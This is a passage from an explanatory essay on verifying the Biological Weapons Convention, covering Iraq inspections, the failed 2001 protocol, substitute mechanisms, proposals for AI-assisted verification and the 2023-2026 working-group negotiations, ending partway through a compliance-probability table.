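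Kraatz-Wadsack, who helped to run the biological monitoring, considers it a success. Nobody has found evidence of banned biological activity in Iraq from 1995 to 1998, when the monitoring was in force, and she credits unannounced visits by knowledgeable inspectors and the team that lived there. The record supports her, especially since American searchers had free access to the country after the invasion of 2003. But sanctions and the threat of bombing were also restraining Iraq, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors would have achieved on their own.

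This kind of accounting was unusually easy in Iraq. UNSCOM pointed out in its final report, quoted in the US congressional report *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, that imports on that scale had no civilian use in a country with such a limited biotechnology industry. In Germany or India, an extra 20 tonnes of growth medium might have gone unnoticed among ordinary commercial purchases. A state that made its own would leave no foreign sales records to check.

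The inspectors could never prove that the weapons were gone. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Kamel told them that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began. But Iraq had done this in secret, in violation of the Council's terms, and inspectors could not confirm the quantities. In a January 1999 report to the Council, UNSCOM said it could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme because it lacked a firm basis for either side of the account. Governments that favoured war in 2003 treated such gaps as a sign of hidden stocks, but searchers found none.

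### Newer methods

Scientists now have better tools than VEREX had. In 2022, Revill and colleagues proposed that the parties repeat the exercise as a "VEREX 2.0", which would revisit the old measures and look at newer ones such as microbial forensics and open-source data.

Microbial forensics compares the genomes of microbes to work out where a sample came from. It is most useful after an outbreak, when investigators have a sample from the victims and something to compare it with. In 2016 researchers sequenced anthrax DNA from tissue that Russian pathologists had kept from the Sverdlovsk victims. They found no sign that anyone had engineered the strain, but they could not tell from the DNA why the army had the bacterium. Even with millions of sequenced samples of the virus that causes COVID-19, scientists and governments still dispute its origin.

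Open-source data has improved too. Commercial satellites now let journalists watch construction at a Russian military institute, though VEREX's objection to satellites still holds. Records from inside laboratories could be more useful. Smith and colleagues report that many laboratories have moved from paper to digital systems that log stocks, equipment and who enters. Drug manufacturers already use AI to pick out unusual readings. An inspector could search years of such records for inconsistencies, whereas a visit shows only a few days. Shared digital ledgers could also reveal whether somebody had altered an entry, but not whether it was false from the start.

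As of March 2026, proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes, or to support verification of the Convention, were largely untested and sometimes politically contentious, according to Smith and colleagues. Software that scanned every laboratory's records would solve the problem of coverage, but because violators are rare, it could produce more false alarms than any inspectorate could follow up.

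Some of the testing has begun. VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, and King's College London presented a method borrowed from nuclear safeguards at a Geneva meeting in August 2026, which UNIDIR (2026) co-organised. They took invented weapons programmes and mapped the steps from obtaining an agent to having a weapon. For each step, they listed what an outsider might observe and asked which monitoring measures would detect it. They applied this method to the yearly reports that parties already exchange and found important gaps. An exercise on paper costs much less than a trial inspection and can cover more cases, but it can't show how inspectors would cope with a host who was deceiving them.

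Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are trying to reconcile inspection with commercial secrecy. Their project, VERIBIO, trains an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process and raise an alarm if somebody substitutes a different strain. The company would not have to reveal the details of its process. The research is at an early stage, and the system would not cover secret sites, because a government would first have to declare the plant and accept the monitoring.

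Inspectors could instead grade facilities rather than find them guilty or innocent. *The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding that the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in November 2025, proposes scoring each facility on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and placing it in one of four tiers. A facility in the worst tier might face a formal investigation. A false alarm would do less damage under this system, since a poor score is not an accusation of making weapons, and inspectors would have a reason to act on dangerous carelessness.

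The scheme is less convincing as a way to find weapons programmes. Bijl and colleagues suggest that inspectors could average the four scores, so good paperwork could offset a worrying stock of agents. A careless university laboratory might score worse than a disciplined military institute hiding a weapons programme. The framework would also need trained auditors and data systems, which the Convention lacks.

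## Why did the inspection protocol fail in 2001?

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators from about 55 states worked in Geneva on a protocol to give the Convention inspectors. The protocol would have been a supplementary treaty, binding only the states that joined it. The negotiating committee, called the Ad Hoc Group, held 24 sessions without agreeing on a treaty or even a report.

Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, writes in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the United States blocked talks on an inspection protocol in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify the ban. The Clinton administration shared this doubt, he writes, but thought that more openness might still deter some cheats. After VEREX had reported on possible measures, a special conference of the parties gave the Ad Hoc Group its mandate in September 1994.

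The mandate had four parts. Western governments mainly wanted measures to promote compliance, Russia demanded definitions of the Convention's terms, and developing countries insisted on measures to carry out Article X, the promise of peaceful exchange. The remaining part was stronger confidence-building measures. Because the group worked by consensus, each camp could hold up the parts it disliked until it got the part it wanted.

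### The composite text

By 1997 the group was working from a "rolling text", a draft in which square brackets marked disputed words. Revill and colleagues count more than 1,000 pairs of brackets in the last version. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered his own version, the composite text, which replaced the brackets with proposed compromises. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) examined it article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text*. They were academics who strongly favoured a protocol, and Graham Pearson had earlier run Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

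The system started with declarations. Each state would report any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date the Convention took effect for it, and its defensive work over the previous ten years. Every year after that, it would declare its biodefence programme, its maximum-containment laboratories, some high-containment laboratories, certain vaccine plants and other production sites, and some work with listed agents. High-containment laboratories, which are one level below maximum containment, would be exempt if their working area was under 100 square metres. The list of agents would only determine what a state had to report and would not narrow the ban in Article I.

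Several European governments expected to declare tens of sites each under the protocol. Britain, by comparison, had declared over 150 under the chemical treaty. A state that filed its declarations very late would lose access to other states' declarations, and the organisation could impose further penalties.

Inspectors would then make random "transparency visits" to declared sites. The text allowed 120 visits a year worldwide, of which 60 to 90 would be random and most of the rest would go to states that had asked for help. No state would receive more than seven random visits a year, so in a country with 70 declared sites, inspectors would reach a typical site at most about once every ten years. The host would also decide how much inspectors saw inside.

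If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the organisation's staff or another state could ask for clarification. The process would begin with letters and a meeting, after which the suspected state could offer a visit. If it did not, the Executive Council, made up of 51 elected member states, could order one. The procedure was weaker for a site that a state had failed to declare. The staff could only ask the state to declare it. If another government raised the matter, the suspected state could choose between two procedures for answering.

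The strongest measure was a challenge investigation, an inspection started because one state accused another of a breach. Investigators could go to the scene of an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, or enter a suspect facility. The Executive Council's voting rule depended on the accusation.

| What the accusing state wants investigated | What the Executive Council must do |
|---|---|
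| Alleged attack on its own territory | Investigation proceeds unless three quarters vote against |
| Alleged attack on another state's territory | Investigation proceeds unless a majority vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak on its own territory | Investigation proceeds unless two thirds vote against |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Investigation proceeds only if a majority vote for it |
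| Suspect facility | Investigation proceeds only if a majority vote for it |

The draft protocol set the strictest rules for the two kinds of request most likely to expose a secret programme. Under the chemical treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under the protocol, an American request to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have needed a majority in favour, and the Soviet Union would then have had the final say on how much access the team got. Still, no state would have had a veto in the protocol's Council, and a government that kept investigators out would have had to do so in view of all the other member states.

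A new organisation would have implemented the protocol through a conference of all members, the Executive Council and a technical secretariat. A separate committee of 57 states would have dealt with cooperation under Article X. The protocol would have entered into force after 65 states ratified it, including a minimum number from each region, so no single country could have blocked it by refusing to ratify.

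### The American refusal

On 25 July 2001, the third day of the last scheduled session, the chief American negotiator told the group that his government could not support the composite text, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) argued that the text would not catch cheats. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, and that the number kept changing. Plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are few and recognisable, so an undeclared one is suspicious. In biology, he said, states would declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. The US government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

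He also objected to the rules for declaring biodefence work. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and so the most secrets to lose. Rules broad enough to cover every defensive project would expose sensitive work, but narrower rules would let a cheating state hide weapons work in laboratories it did not have to declare.

Mahley said companies were at risk too, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of the market its owner expects, and its layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. A firm could refuse to show these things, but refusing might make it look guilty.

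Mahley also objected to demands by some delegations that existing export-control arrangements end once the protocol took effect. These demands were aimed mainly at the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls. Mahley called any weakening of such controls "flatly unacceptable". But he was objecting mostly to what other governments were asking for. Ward acknowledges that Tóth had left the most radical proposals out of his text.

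Mahley argued that inspections would bring almost no benefit and some risk. If he was right about the benefit, even a small risk was enough to reject the protocol.

### Deterrence without certain detection

The protocol's defenders hoped it would make a government tempted to cheat less sure of getting away with it. Such a government would have to keep its declarations consistent for years and be ready to explain anything that didn't fit, and a defector's tip could lead to an investigation. The defenders didn't claim that inspectors would reliably find a hidden laboratory, and by the last sessions most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification". Pearson and colleagues compared the system to a jigsaw, in which one can judge the picture without every piece. Australia told the group that the protocol would make cheating harder, and Brazil said that no treaty could be foolproof.

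Some Americans supported the protocol. James Leonard, who had led the US delegation when states negotiated the Convention, told a House of Representatives hearing on 10 July that the protocol had clear imperfections but would improve American security. Mahley also testified at that hearing (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). Before the decision, the Arms Control Association warned that rejecting the protocol would be a "stunning mistake", and pointed out that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had just testified that 13 nations were seeking biological weapons.

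Mahley was probably right about random visits. Ninety visits a year worldwide would have had little chance of exposing a small programme, even if the host let the visitors see everything. The protocol's defenders had a better case on clarification and challenge investigations, which inspectors could aim at particular sites. Under it, the Soviet Union would have had to declare many of Biopreparat's laboratories or explain why it had not. In his speech, Mahley hardly discussed challenge investigations, except to complain that other delegations wanted to restrict them after outbreaks. Yet Ward writes that both factions in the American government had wanted strong ones.

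### Drug companies and secret projects

Revill and colleagues write that the powerful American drug and biotechnology industries feared inspections would lead to the theft of commercial secrets. They cite Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, who thought that chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of guilt about their industry's role in chemical weapons. Drug companies had no such history to make up for. Pfizer had already resisted the Russian visit in 1994.

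The composite text addressed much of this concern by letting the host control access, and Australia said openly that it did not share the American fear. But a drug company gains nothing from an inspection, so even a small risk is a reason to oppose one. It is harder to say how much the industry's opposition affected the decision, because officials had their own objections. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote a later reflection that the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders. If that is right, those leaders had little reason to overrule the companies or the biodefence agencies.

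Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed more about what those agencies were protecting. The government had been secretly copying the steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. In Project Clear Vision (1997–2000), a CIA contractor built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon set up a small production plant to see what an amateur group could achieve with commercial equipment. Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a modified strain of anthrax.

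The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said at a briefing that the United States had complied with the Convention in every case (State Department, International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001). The White House called the work purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). That is a reasonable defence of Projects Bacchus and Jefferson, because Article I allows protective work.

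Clear Vision was harder to defend, because that allowance does not cover devices "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The government could argue that a copy built for a test is not designed for hostile purposes. Critics could answer that a bomblet has the same design whoever owns it. Both readings fit the words, but the critics' is safer for the treaty, because the American reading would make it easier for another state with a real weapons programme to pass off a prototype as a study of the threat.

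The United States had left Clear Vision out of its yearly reports to the other parties. Administration officials said that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The disclosure therefore supports Mahley's claim that inspections threatened biodefence, but it also shows why other countries might have wanted them. Inspectors who found a germ bomblet in Iran would hardly have accepted that it was for research. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reported that foreign governments still said little in public. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure.

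### Did Washington kill it alone?

Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American announcement. He was a party to the dispute, but he supports much of his account with the group's working papers. He writes that Russia wanted the protocol to define more than a dozen of the Convention's terms. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty simply because it did not know what the words meant. Ward says Russia also wanted the protocol to set quantities of agents below which a facility would count as innocent, which would have let a state do offensive work legally by staying below the limit.

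Russia also wanted to keep control of investigations. At first it proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise them. It later proposed a long review process that would exclude evidence from defectors such as Pasechnik. It opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans brought up Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation repeated the story about tainted meat, despite Yeltsin's admission.

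China joined Russia in asking Tóth to remove investigations of outbreaks from his text. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultations before any challenge investigation, and Pakistan also wanted the right to refuse one on grounds of national security. Iran said there would be no protocol unless the group settled the dispute over exports. In May 2001 seven states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, called for a return to the rolling text and its thousand brackets. Western governments also disagreed with each other. The European Union wanted a system close to the chemical treaty's, while the United States wanted something smaller.

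By July the mood had apparently improved. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the composite text as the basis for a deal. Iran said it was ready to discuss the text, and India's ambassador said he was confident that the group could conclude a protocol (Sood 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*). But the sincerity of this support was never tested. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001) reports a suspicion among diplomats that some delegations had endorsed the text to score easy political points, because they expected the Americans to reject it anyway.

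The protocol's rule on entry into force allowed the other states to go ahead without the United States, but they decided not to. Many diplomats thought that a protocol without the world's largest biotechnology industry would be meaningless, and some expected Russia and China to stay out too, which would have left friendly countries inspecting one another.

Washington therefore ended the negotiation, but the protocol was probably not about to succeed anyway. Ward notes that the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties both came out of chairmen's texts that several states had attacked, so a deal was possible. But Tóth would have had to satisfy Russia and China on outbreak investigations, most easily by giving up a measure that might have exposed an accident like Sverdlovsk. That would have given the United States even less reason to accept the protocol.

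### A mandate nobody can use

The group spent its last three weeks trying to write a report. By 16 August it had provisionally agreed on a paragraph saying that its mandate remained in force. Cuba and Iran then insisted that the report record the American rejection, and the United States refused to let the report name any country. The session broke up early on 18 August without a report.

The Convention's fifth review conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States that autumn, but the attacks did not bring governments closer to agreement on inspections. On 7 December, the last day, when delegates had agreed on most of a final declaration, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. European delegations, which had expected to leave the question open, were furious. Tóth, who also chaired this meeting, suspended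 the conference for a year to stop it from failing outright.

The parties have never withdrawn the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Ward wrote in 2004 that the group and its mandate still existed legally, though the group had not met since August 2001. When the parties set up a new working group in 2022, they noted that their decision was "without prejudice to the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). This wording let governments support the decision whether they wanted to resume the old negotiation or considered it dead. Under the consensus rule, the United States cannot cancel the mandate alone, and states that want to use it cannot restart the talks while Washington objects.

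## What do states use in place of inspections, and can they agree on more?

Governments rely on yearly reports, formal consultations, complaints to the Security Council and their own intelligence services to judge whether others obey the Convention. The UN has a separate procedure for investigating alleged attacks, and exporting states try to keep sensitive equipment away from buyers they distrust. Since 2023, a working group open to all parties has been negotiating additions, including a possible return to verification.

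### Yearly reports

The parties agreed on the first confidence-building measures in 1986 and added more in 1991. By 15 April each year, every government is supposed to complete forms on its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and any past offensive or defensive work. The commitment is political, so a government that sends nothing does not break the treaty.

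Through most of the 2010s, fewer than half of the parties reported each year. The share passed half in the early 2020s and has stayed just above that. Many of the states that don't report are small and have little to declare, and some lack an official with the time to gather the information. Some governments publish their reports, and some share them only with other parties.

Reports can be useful even though nobody checks them. In 1992 Russia used the form on past programmes to acknowledge Soviet offensive work, although Western officials thought the account badly incomplete. Other governments can also compare a written statement with satellite pictures or a defector's story. But the reports are least informative about the states that cause the most concern, such as North Korea. Even the United States left its copy of a Soviet bomblet out of its reports.

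A few governments go further and invite foreign experts to visit. In 2018 Georgia let visitors into a laboratory in Tbilisi where Russia had alleged that American weapons work was taking place. The visitors found nothing inconsistent with the laboratory's stated purpose, but Russia had declined to take part and kept making the accusation. A visit like this can reassure governments that were already inclined to believe the host.

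The BWC Working Group's draft report of October 2025 proposed training officials, accepting partial reports from governments that can't manage a full one, and reviewing the forms every five years. The scope of the forms is also in question. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that measures must cover the full range of threats, including attacks on agriculture and materiel and risks that AI makes possible. Russia wants a new form on military biological laboratories abroad, which would mainly affect the United States.

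### Consultations and complaints

In 1997, Cuba became the first state to ask for a formal meeting of all the parties under Article V. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American government plane release a mist over Matanzas province in October 1996, and some weeks later a crop-destroying insect appeared there. The United States said its pilot had released smoke so that the Cuban crew could see him.

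The parties met in Geneva for three days in August 1997, under a British chairman, and then sent him their views in writing. Most of the governments that replied saw no link between the flight and the insects. In December the chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. Nobody had the authority to examine the plane or take samples from the fields.

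Russia requested the second such meeting, held in September 2022, over its claim that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions at length. Most of the states that spoke rejected the charge, but a handful supported Russia. The meeting ended without a finding because any finding required consensus.

In October 2022 Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed a resolution to set up a commission of the Council's 15 members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto.

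Russia's charge was a poor test of Article VI, since few governments thought it plausible. The Council might have treated a stronger case differently, although a permanent member could still have vetoed an investigation. The United States was the accused in both consultations, and although most governments believed the United States, neither meeting could formally clear it. Cuba and Russia could therefore say that their questions remained open.

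### Investigating an attack

In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of states using chemical, biological or toxin weapons. Any member state can request an investigation, and the Security Council cannot veto the decision to start one. The Secretary-General draws on a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. The team still needs a country's consent to enter, which a country that had been attacked would normally give.

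The last investigation under the Secretary-General's procedure was in Syria in 2013, where a UN team confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus but had no mandate to say who. The team depended heavily on staff and laboratories from the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty. There is no equivalent organisation for biological weapons, and the procedure has never been used to investigate a biological attack. Several European governments have paid for training and laboratory exercises to prepare the experts on the list for such an investigation.

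The procedure covers only alleged use. It does not cover the secret production or storage of a weapon, or an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk unless another government claims it was an attack. It is probably the strongest of the substitutes for inspections, but investigators can begin only after people, animals or crops have fallen ill.

### Intelligence

In 1969 Nixon offered intelligence as an answer to the lack of inspectors, and it is still the only substitute that can reveal a hidden programme before anyone uses a weapon. Its record is mixed. British and American agencies believed Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from the Soviet Union in 1989, and he was telling the truth. A decade later an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, relied on this account when he made the case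 for war to the Security Council in February 2003. The laboratories did not exist, and the engineer admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

Visits to the Soviet institutes supported Pasechnik's account. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no mobile laboratories by early 2003, but the American and British governments went to war without waiting for them to finish.

American officials have also retreated from accusations. In 2002 a senior State Department official, John Bolton, said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2005 the intelligence agencies were unsure whether it had one, and the department's latest report does not list Cuba. Outsiders cannot tell whether Cuba changed its activities or analysts changed their assessment.

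Most of the Convention's parties have no intelligence service that could find a foreign weapons programme. They have to rely on what a few powerful governments choose to tell them, and those governments seldom reveal their sources. A small state may reasonably suspect that an accusation is based more on politics than on evidence, especially since the claims about Iraq's weapons made before the 2003 invasion proved wrong.

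### Who decides what may be sold

Most of the large exporters belong to the Australia Group, which governments formed in 1985 after Iraq bought the ingredients for chemical weapons abroad. The group added biological agents and equipment in the early 1990s. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They agree on lists of items that need an export licence, tell one another when they refuse a sale, and consult before selling something another member has refused. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a sale.

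These controls can slow a government that lacks its own industry, but they have much less effect on one that makes its own equipment or can buy from a seller outside the group. Nobody can measure the effect well, because governments keep their refusals confidential and a refused buyer doesn't explain what it wanted the equipment for. Licence records can also help investigators later, as import records did in Iraq.

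Importing countries object that export controls also obstruct legitimate medicine and research. They cite Article X's promise of peaceful exchange, while exporters cite Article III's ban on helping others acquire biological weapons. According to CBW Events, some importers want a way to challenge refused licences, while exporters insist on a sovereign right to decide whether to grant them. Negotiators discuss these objections together with economic sanctions, which several delegations call "unilateral coercive measures".

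The parties have agreed to statements that support both sides. The draft of October 2025 cites six review conferences at which they said that nobody should use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. It also cites three at which they called for effective national export controls, so that sales go ahead only when the intended use is permitted. The statements are compatible in principle, but they leave open who decides whether a particular buyer's purpose is peaceful.

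An appeals body would help an honest buyer whose order a foreign official had refused too cautiously. But a government that refused a sale because of secret intelligence would have to reveal it or lose the appeal, and a buyer with a weapons programme could use the appeal to learn what others knew. Exporters therefore have a good reason to keep the final decision, though importers can reasonably doubt that they always make it fairly. India criticised the Australia Group for decades before joining it in 2018, when India already had a large drug industry of its own.

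### A new working group

Negotiations on strengthening the Convention resumed after the ninth review conference, in December 2022. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, announced at the conference that it would form a regional group with itself as the only member, according to CBW Events. The parties still agreed to set up a working group to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", in seven areas, among them verification, yearly reports, science and Article X. The group would work by consensus and have 60 days of substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026.

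The parties also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms. One would organise cooperation and assistance under Article X, with a fund to pay for it, and the other would advise the parties on science. By August 2026 negotiators had settled much of the scientific body's design. A large review group would be open to experts from all the parties, and a reporting committee of up to 25 would write its annual reports. The experts would act as individuals.

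The parties currently have no scientific advisers of this kind. UNODA's programme for the August session listed a 45-minute briefing on AI and biological risk, organised by a Swiss-based institute, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It was a side event, and delegates had no duty to attend or act on it.

Negotiators treat the two mechanisms as a pair. CBW Events reports that they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other, because some delegates think the mechanisms need equal prominence. The pairing allows a bargain between states that mainly want scientific advice and states that mainly want assistance, but it also means that a dispute over the fund can delay the scientific advice mechanism.

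### The verification text

The October 2025 draft proposed another working group rather than inspections. The group would develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". It would consider site visits, off-site methods, compulsory declarations, rapid investigations of alleged breaches and the possible creation of an international organisation. Governments could volunteer to test inspection methods with their own industries and share the results.

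The new group would also need consensus, and would report to the eleventh review conference, which CBW Events expects in 2032. States would then have to sign and ratify any treaty. So even if everything went well, inspectors would be unlikely to start work before the mid-2030s, unless the parties called a special conference earlier.

The working group did not finish its report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, so its chairman, Frederico Meyer, called an extra session for February. Delegates there agreed that a verification group should exist but argued over what it might produce. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute over the words "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations objected to "possible" because they think no verification system works unless it is legally binding. Others wanted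 to allow voluntary measures alongside a binding core. A Dutch diplomat consulted both camps and concluded that the chairman's original wording was still the best basis.

The United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted to include Article X, so that inspectors would also check whether rich countries were sharing technology. Others pointed out that other articles contain prohibitions too, such as Article III's ban on transfers. The American proposal would have given inspectors a clearer job, but it would have left out Article X, which many poorer states care about most.

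In August the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India asked for rules that would apply equally to every party. On the last day the Dutch facilitator proposed that the new group could discuss three topics taken from the structure of Article I: banned activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. All the delegations accepted this compromise, and CBW Events reports that they then agreed on almost all of the list of topics. The list contains little about how anyone would check compliance. The facilitator told the meeting that he had tried not to prescribe too much, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

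### The American proposal for AI

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details. The announcement surprised many specialists because the United States had opposed negotiations on legally binding verification for most of the time since 2001.

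There has been little concrete follow-up in public. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August sessions of 2026 mention no American text for such a system. The clearest sign of follow-up is a side event that the United States and Germany held on 19 August. According to UNODA's programme, the speakers were to discuss practical uses of AI "to modernize BWC implementation", and longer-term possibilities for when the models are more mature and more data is available. Helping governments implement a treaty is a much smaller aim than verifying whether they comply with it.

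The lack of data is a political problem as well as a technical one. Software could search public sources without anyone's permission, but an inspectorate could examine a laboratory's stock records or production logs only if governments handed them over, and the Convention doesn't oblige them to. An AI system for verification would therefore need states to accept much the same legal duties that American negotiators have been questioning, and without those duties it would be a tool for national intelligence.

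States would also find it hard to trust each other's systems. If an American system flagged a Russian institute, Russia would want to know who had trained the system and on what data. The parties could run a shared system instead, but they would have to agree on who controlled it. In August they were still arguing over who may pay into a fund for training and assistance.

### What was still open in August

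The chairman used colours to track progress on the draft. Delegates marked text green when they had agreed on it in a formal meeting, and yellow when they had agreed on it only in informal talks. Green and yellow text together made up about 60 per cent of the draft at the start of the February session and 75 per cent at the end. When the August session closed on the 21st, the secretariat put the share at 93.5 per cent.

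The percentage makes the draft look closer to completion than it was, because it is a share of the words, and the remaining words included the ones delegations cared about most. Even green text was provisional, since a delegation could go back on it if the whole report failed. Yellow text was less settled still. On the first day in August, the chairman tried to turn the yellow paragraphs green, and somebody objected to the first one. He asked delegates why they now refused wording they had agreed to in informal talks.

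The main disputes, as CBW Events and the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting record them, were as follows.

| Open question | Who objected to what |
|---|---|
| Consensus in the new bodies | Russia linked part of the scientific body's rules to the consensus principle; Germany wanted the words "by consensus" left in brackets |
| Powers of the annual meeting of parties | Some states wanted it to take decisions between review conferences; Russia objected to a mention of it in a rule on replacing experts |
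| Money for the cooperation fund | The United States opposed wording that would let donors other than states parties contribute; the Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to pay |
| Choice of scientific experts | The United States alone held out against a compromise on geographical and gender balance; Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo resisted weaker wording |
| Reports on cooperation | The draft said that an advisory group "should" write one; the United States and Germany preferred "may", and Iran wanted "will" |
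| Export controls and sanctions | Importing and exporting states disagreed over how to mention Article X |

In his introduction to the August session, Richard Guthrie of CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. According to his account of the week, the United States also objected, as the only delegation to speak against outside donors. He thought its position might reflect a change in national policy.

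States could still compromise. On the last morning, a Peruvian diplomat offered a text on yearly reports that balanced proposals for new forms against proposals for voluntary visits and similar measures. At first only the United States and Iran asked for more time, and the chairman joked that he had finally found something they agreed on. In the afternoon Australia also asked for time, because its small delegation could not attend all the parallel talks. It withdrew its reservation within the hour, and the meeting accepted the text.

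### One clause and fifteen delegations

The same morning, the delegates discussed a clause about export rules, which India and Norway had negotiated in a small group. It called on the parties to ensure that their national regulations on international exchanges and transfers "are consistent with the Convention". The dispute was over the phrase that came next, "including inter alia Article 10". (Inter alia means "among other things".)

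The chairman asked whether he could mark the clause green. If nobody had spoken, the parties would have agreed to it. The United States objected that naming Article X without Article III would unbalance the text. France, Germany, Japan and Mali, among others, also wanted the sentence to end at "Convention". Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China wanted to keep the phrase, since the section was about cooperation. India pointed out that everyone in the small group had said they could live with the wording, even if they didn't like it.

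The United States then offered to accept the mention of Article X if the parties added a clause encouraging assistance under that article to support the whole Convention, including Article III. Cuba said this would open a Pandora's box, and China saw no direct connection between the two articles. South Africa suggested marking the agreed words green and leaving the rest for later. Iran refused and proposed its own clause discouraging states from using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. The chairman, who had been pleading with delegates not to load the text with additions, adjourned the meeting for lunch.

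At least 15 delegations had spoken, and the delegates had agreed on the introduction to the clause and on a neighbouring clause, but the clause itself was still open at the end of the day. It would not have bound anyone, because the report only makes recommendations. The phrase would not have changed much in law either, since a regulation consistent with the whole Convention is already consistent with Article X. But an importer could have quoted the phrase the next time an exporter refused a licence.

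A delegation that accepts part of a text early gives up bargaining power under the consensus rule, which is probably why Iran would not accept even the undisputed words. The rule also made India's small group less useful. Its members could reach a compromise in private, but any of them could reopen it in the full meeting without losing anything, and states outside the group had no part in it.

In February, several delegations defended consensus as the basis of multilateral work, and they had a point. A majority vote would have ended the argument quickly, but the losing side would have included either the United States and much of Europe or China and Iran. Outvoted exporters would have gone on refusing licences. States also find it harder to disown a text they have all accepted, which matters more when no court or inspectorate will enforce it.

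### The last five days

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix, 2026) describes transfer controls as still "deeply contested" after the August session, with five negotiating days left. UNODA scheduled those days for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the parties' annual meeting was to follow from 14 to 16 December. At the start of December, the result was still open. The annual meeting was due to choose dates in 2027 for the review conference, which would have to adopt the report before any of it took effect.

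Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and that the parties would not repeat the effort. Guthrie agrees that a failure would make it hard for the 2027 conference to achieve much, since many states would not want to pay for four more years of talks. But he has seen negotiators settle many disputes in the last days before a deadline.

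Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would be better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would avoid the argument over trade. Its parties could work on investigating alleged attacks and on the scientific advice investigators would need. However, the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, so a state could secretly develop them without violating it.

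## Does a larger number of capable states make a ban harder to enforce?

More than 100 countries could probably make at least a crude biological weapon, and that number looks like an obvious reason for the Convention's troubles. Enforcing a ban on that many governments means monitoring all of them, rather than just the two in a bilateral treaty, and it seems likely that at least one will try to cheat.

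### The arithmetic

Suppose each capable state obeys a ban with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all n states obey is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Capable states (n) | Chance that all comply | Average number of violators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

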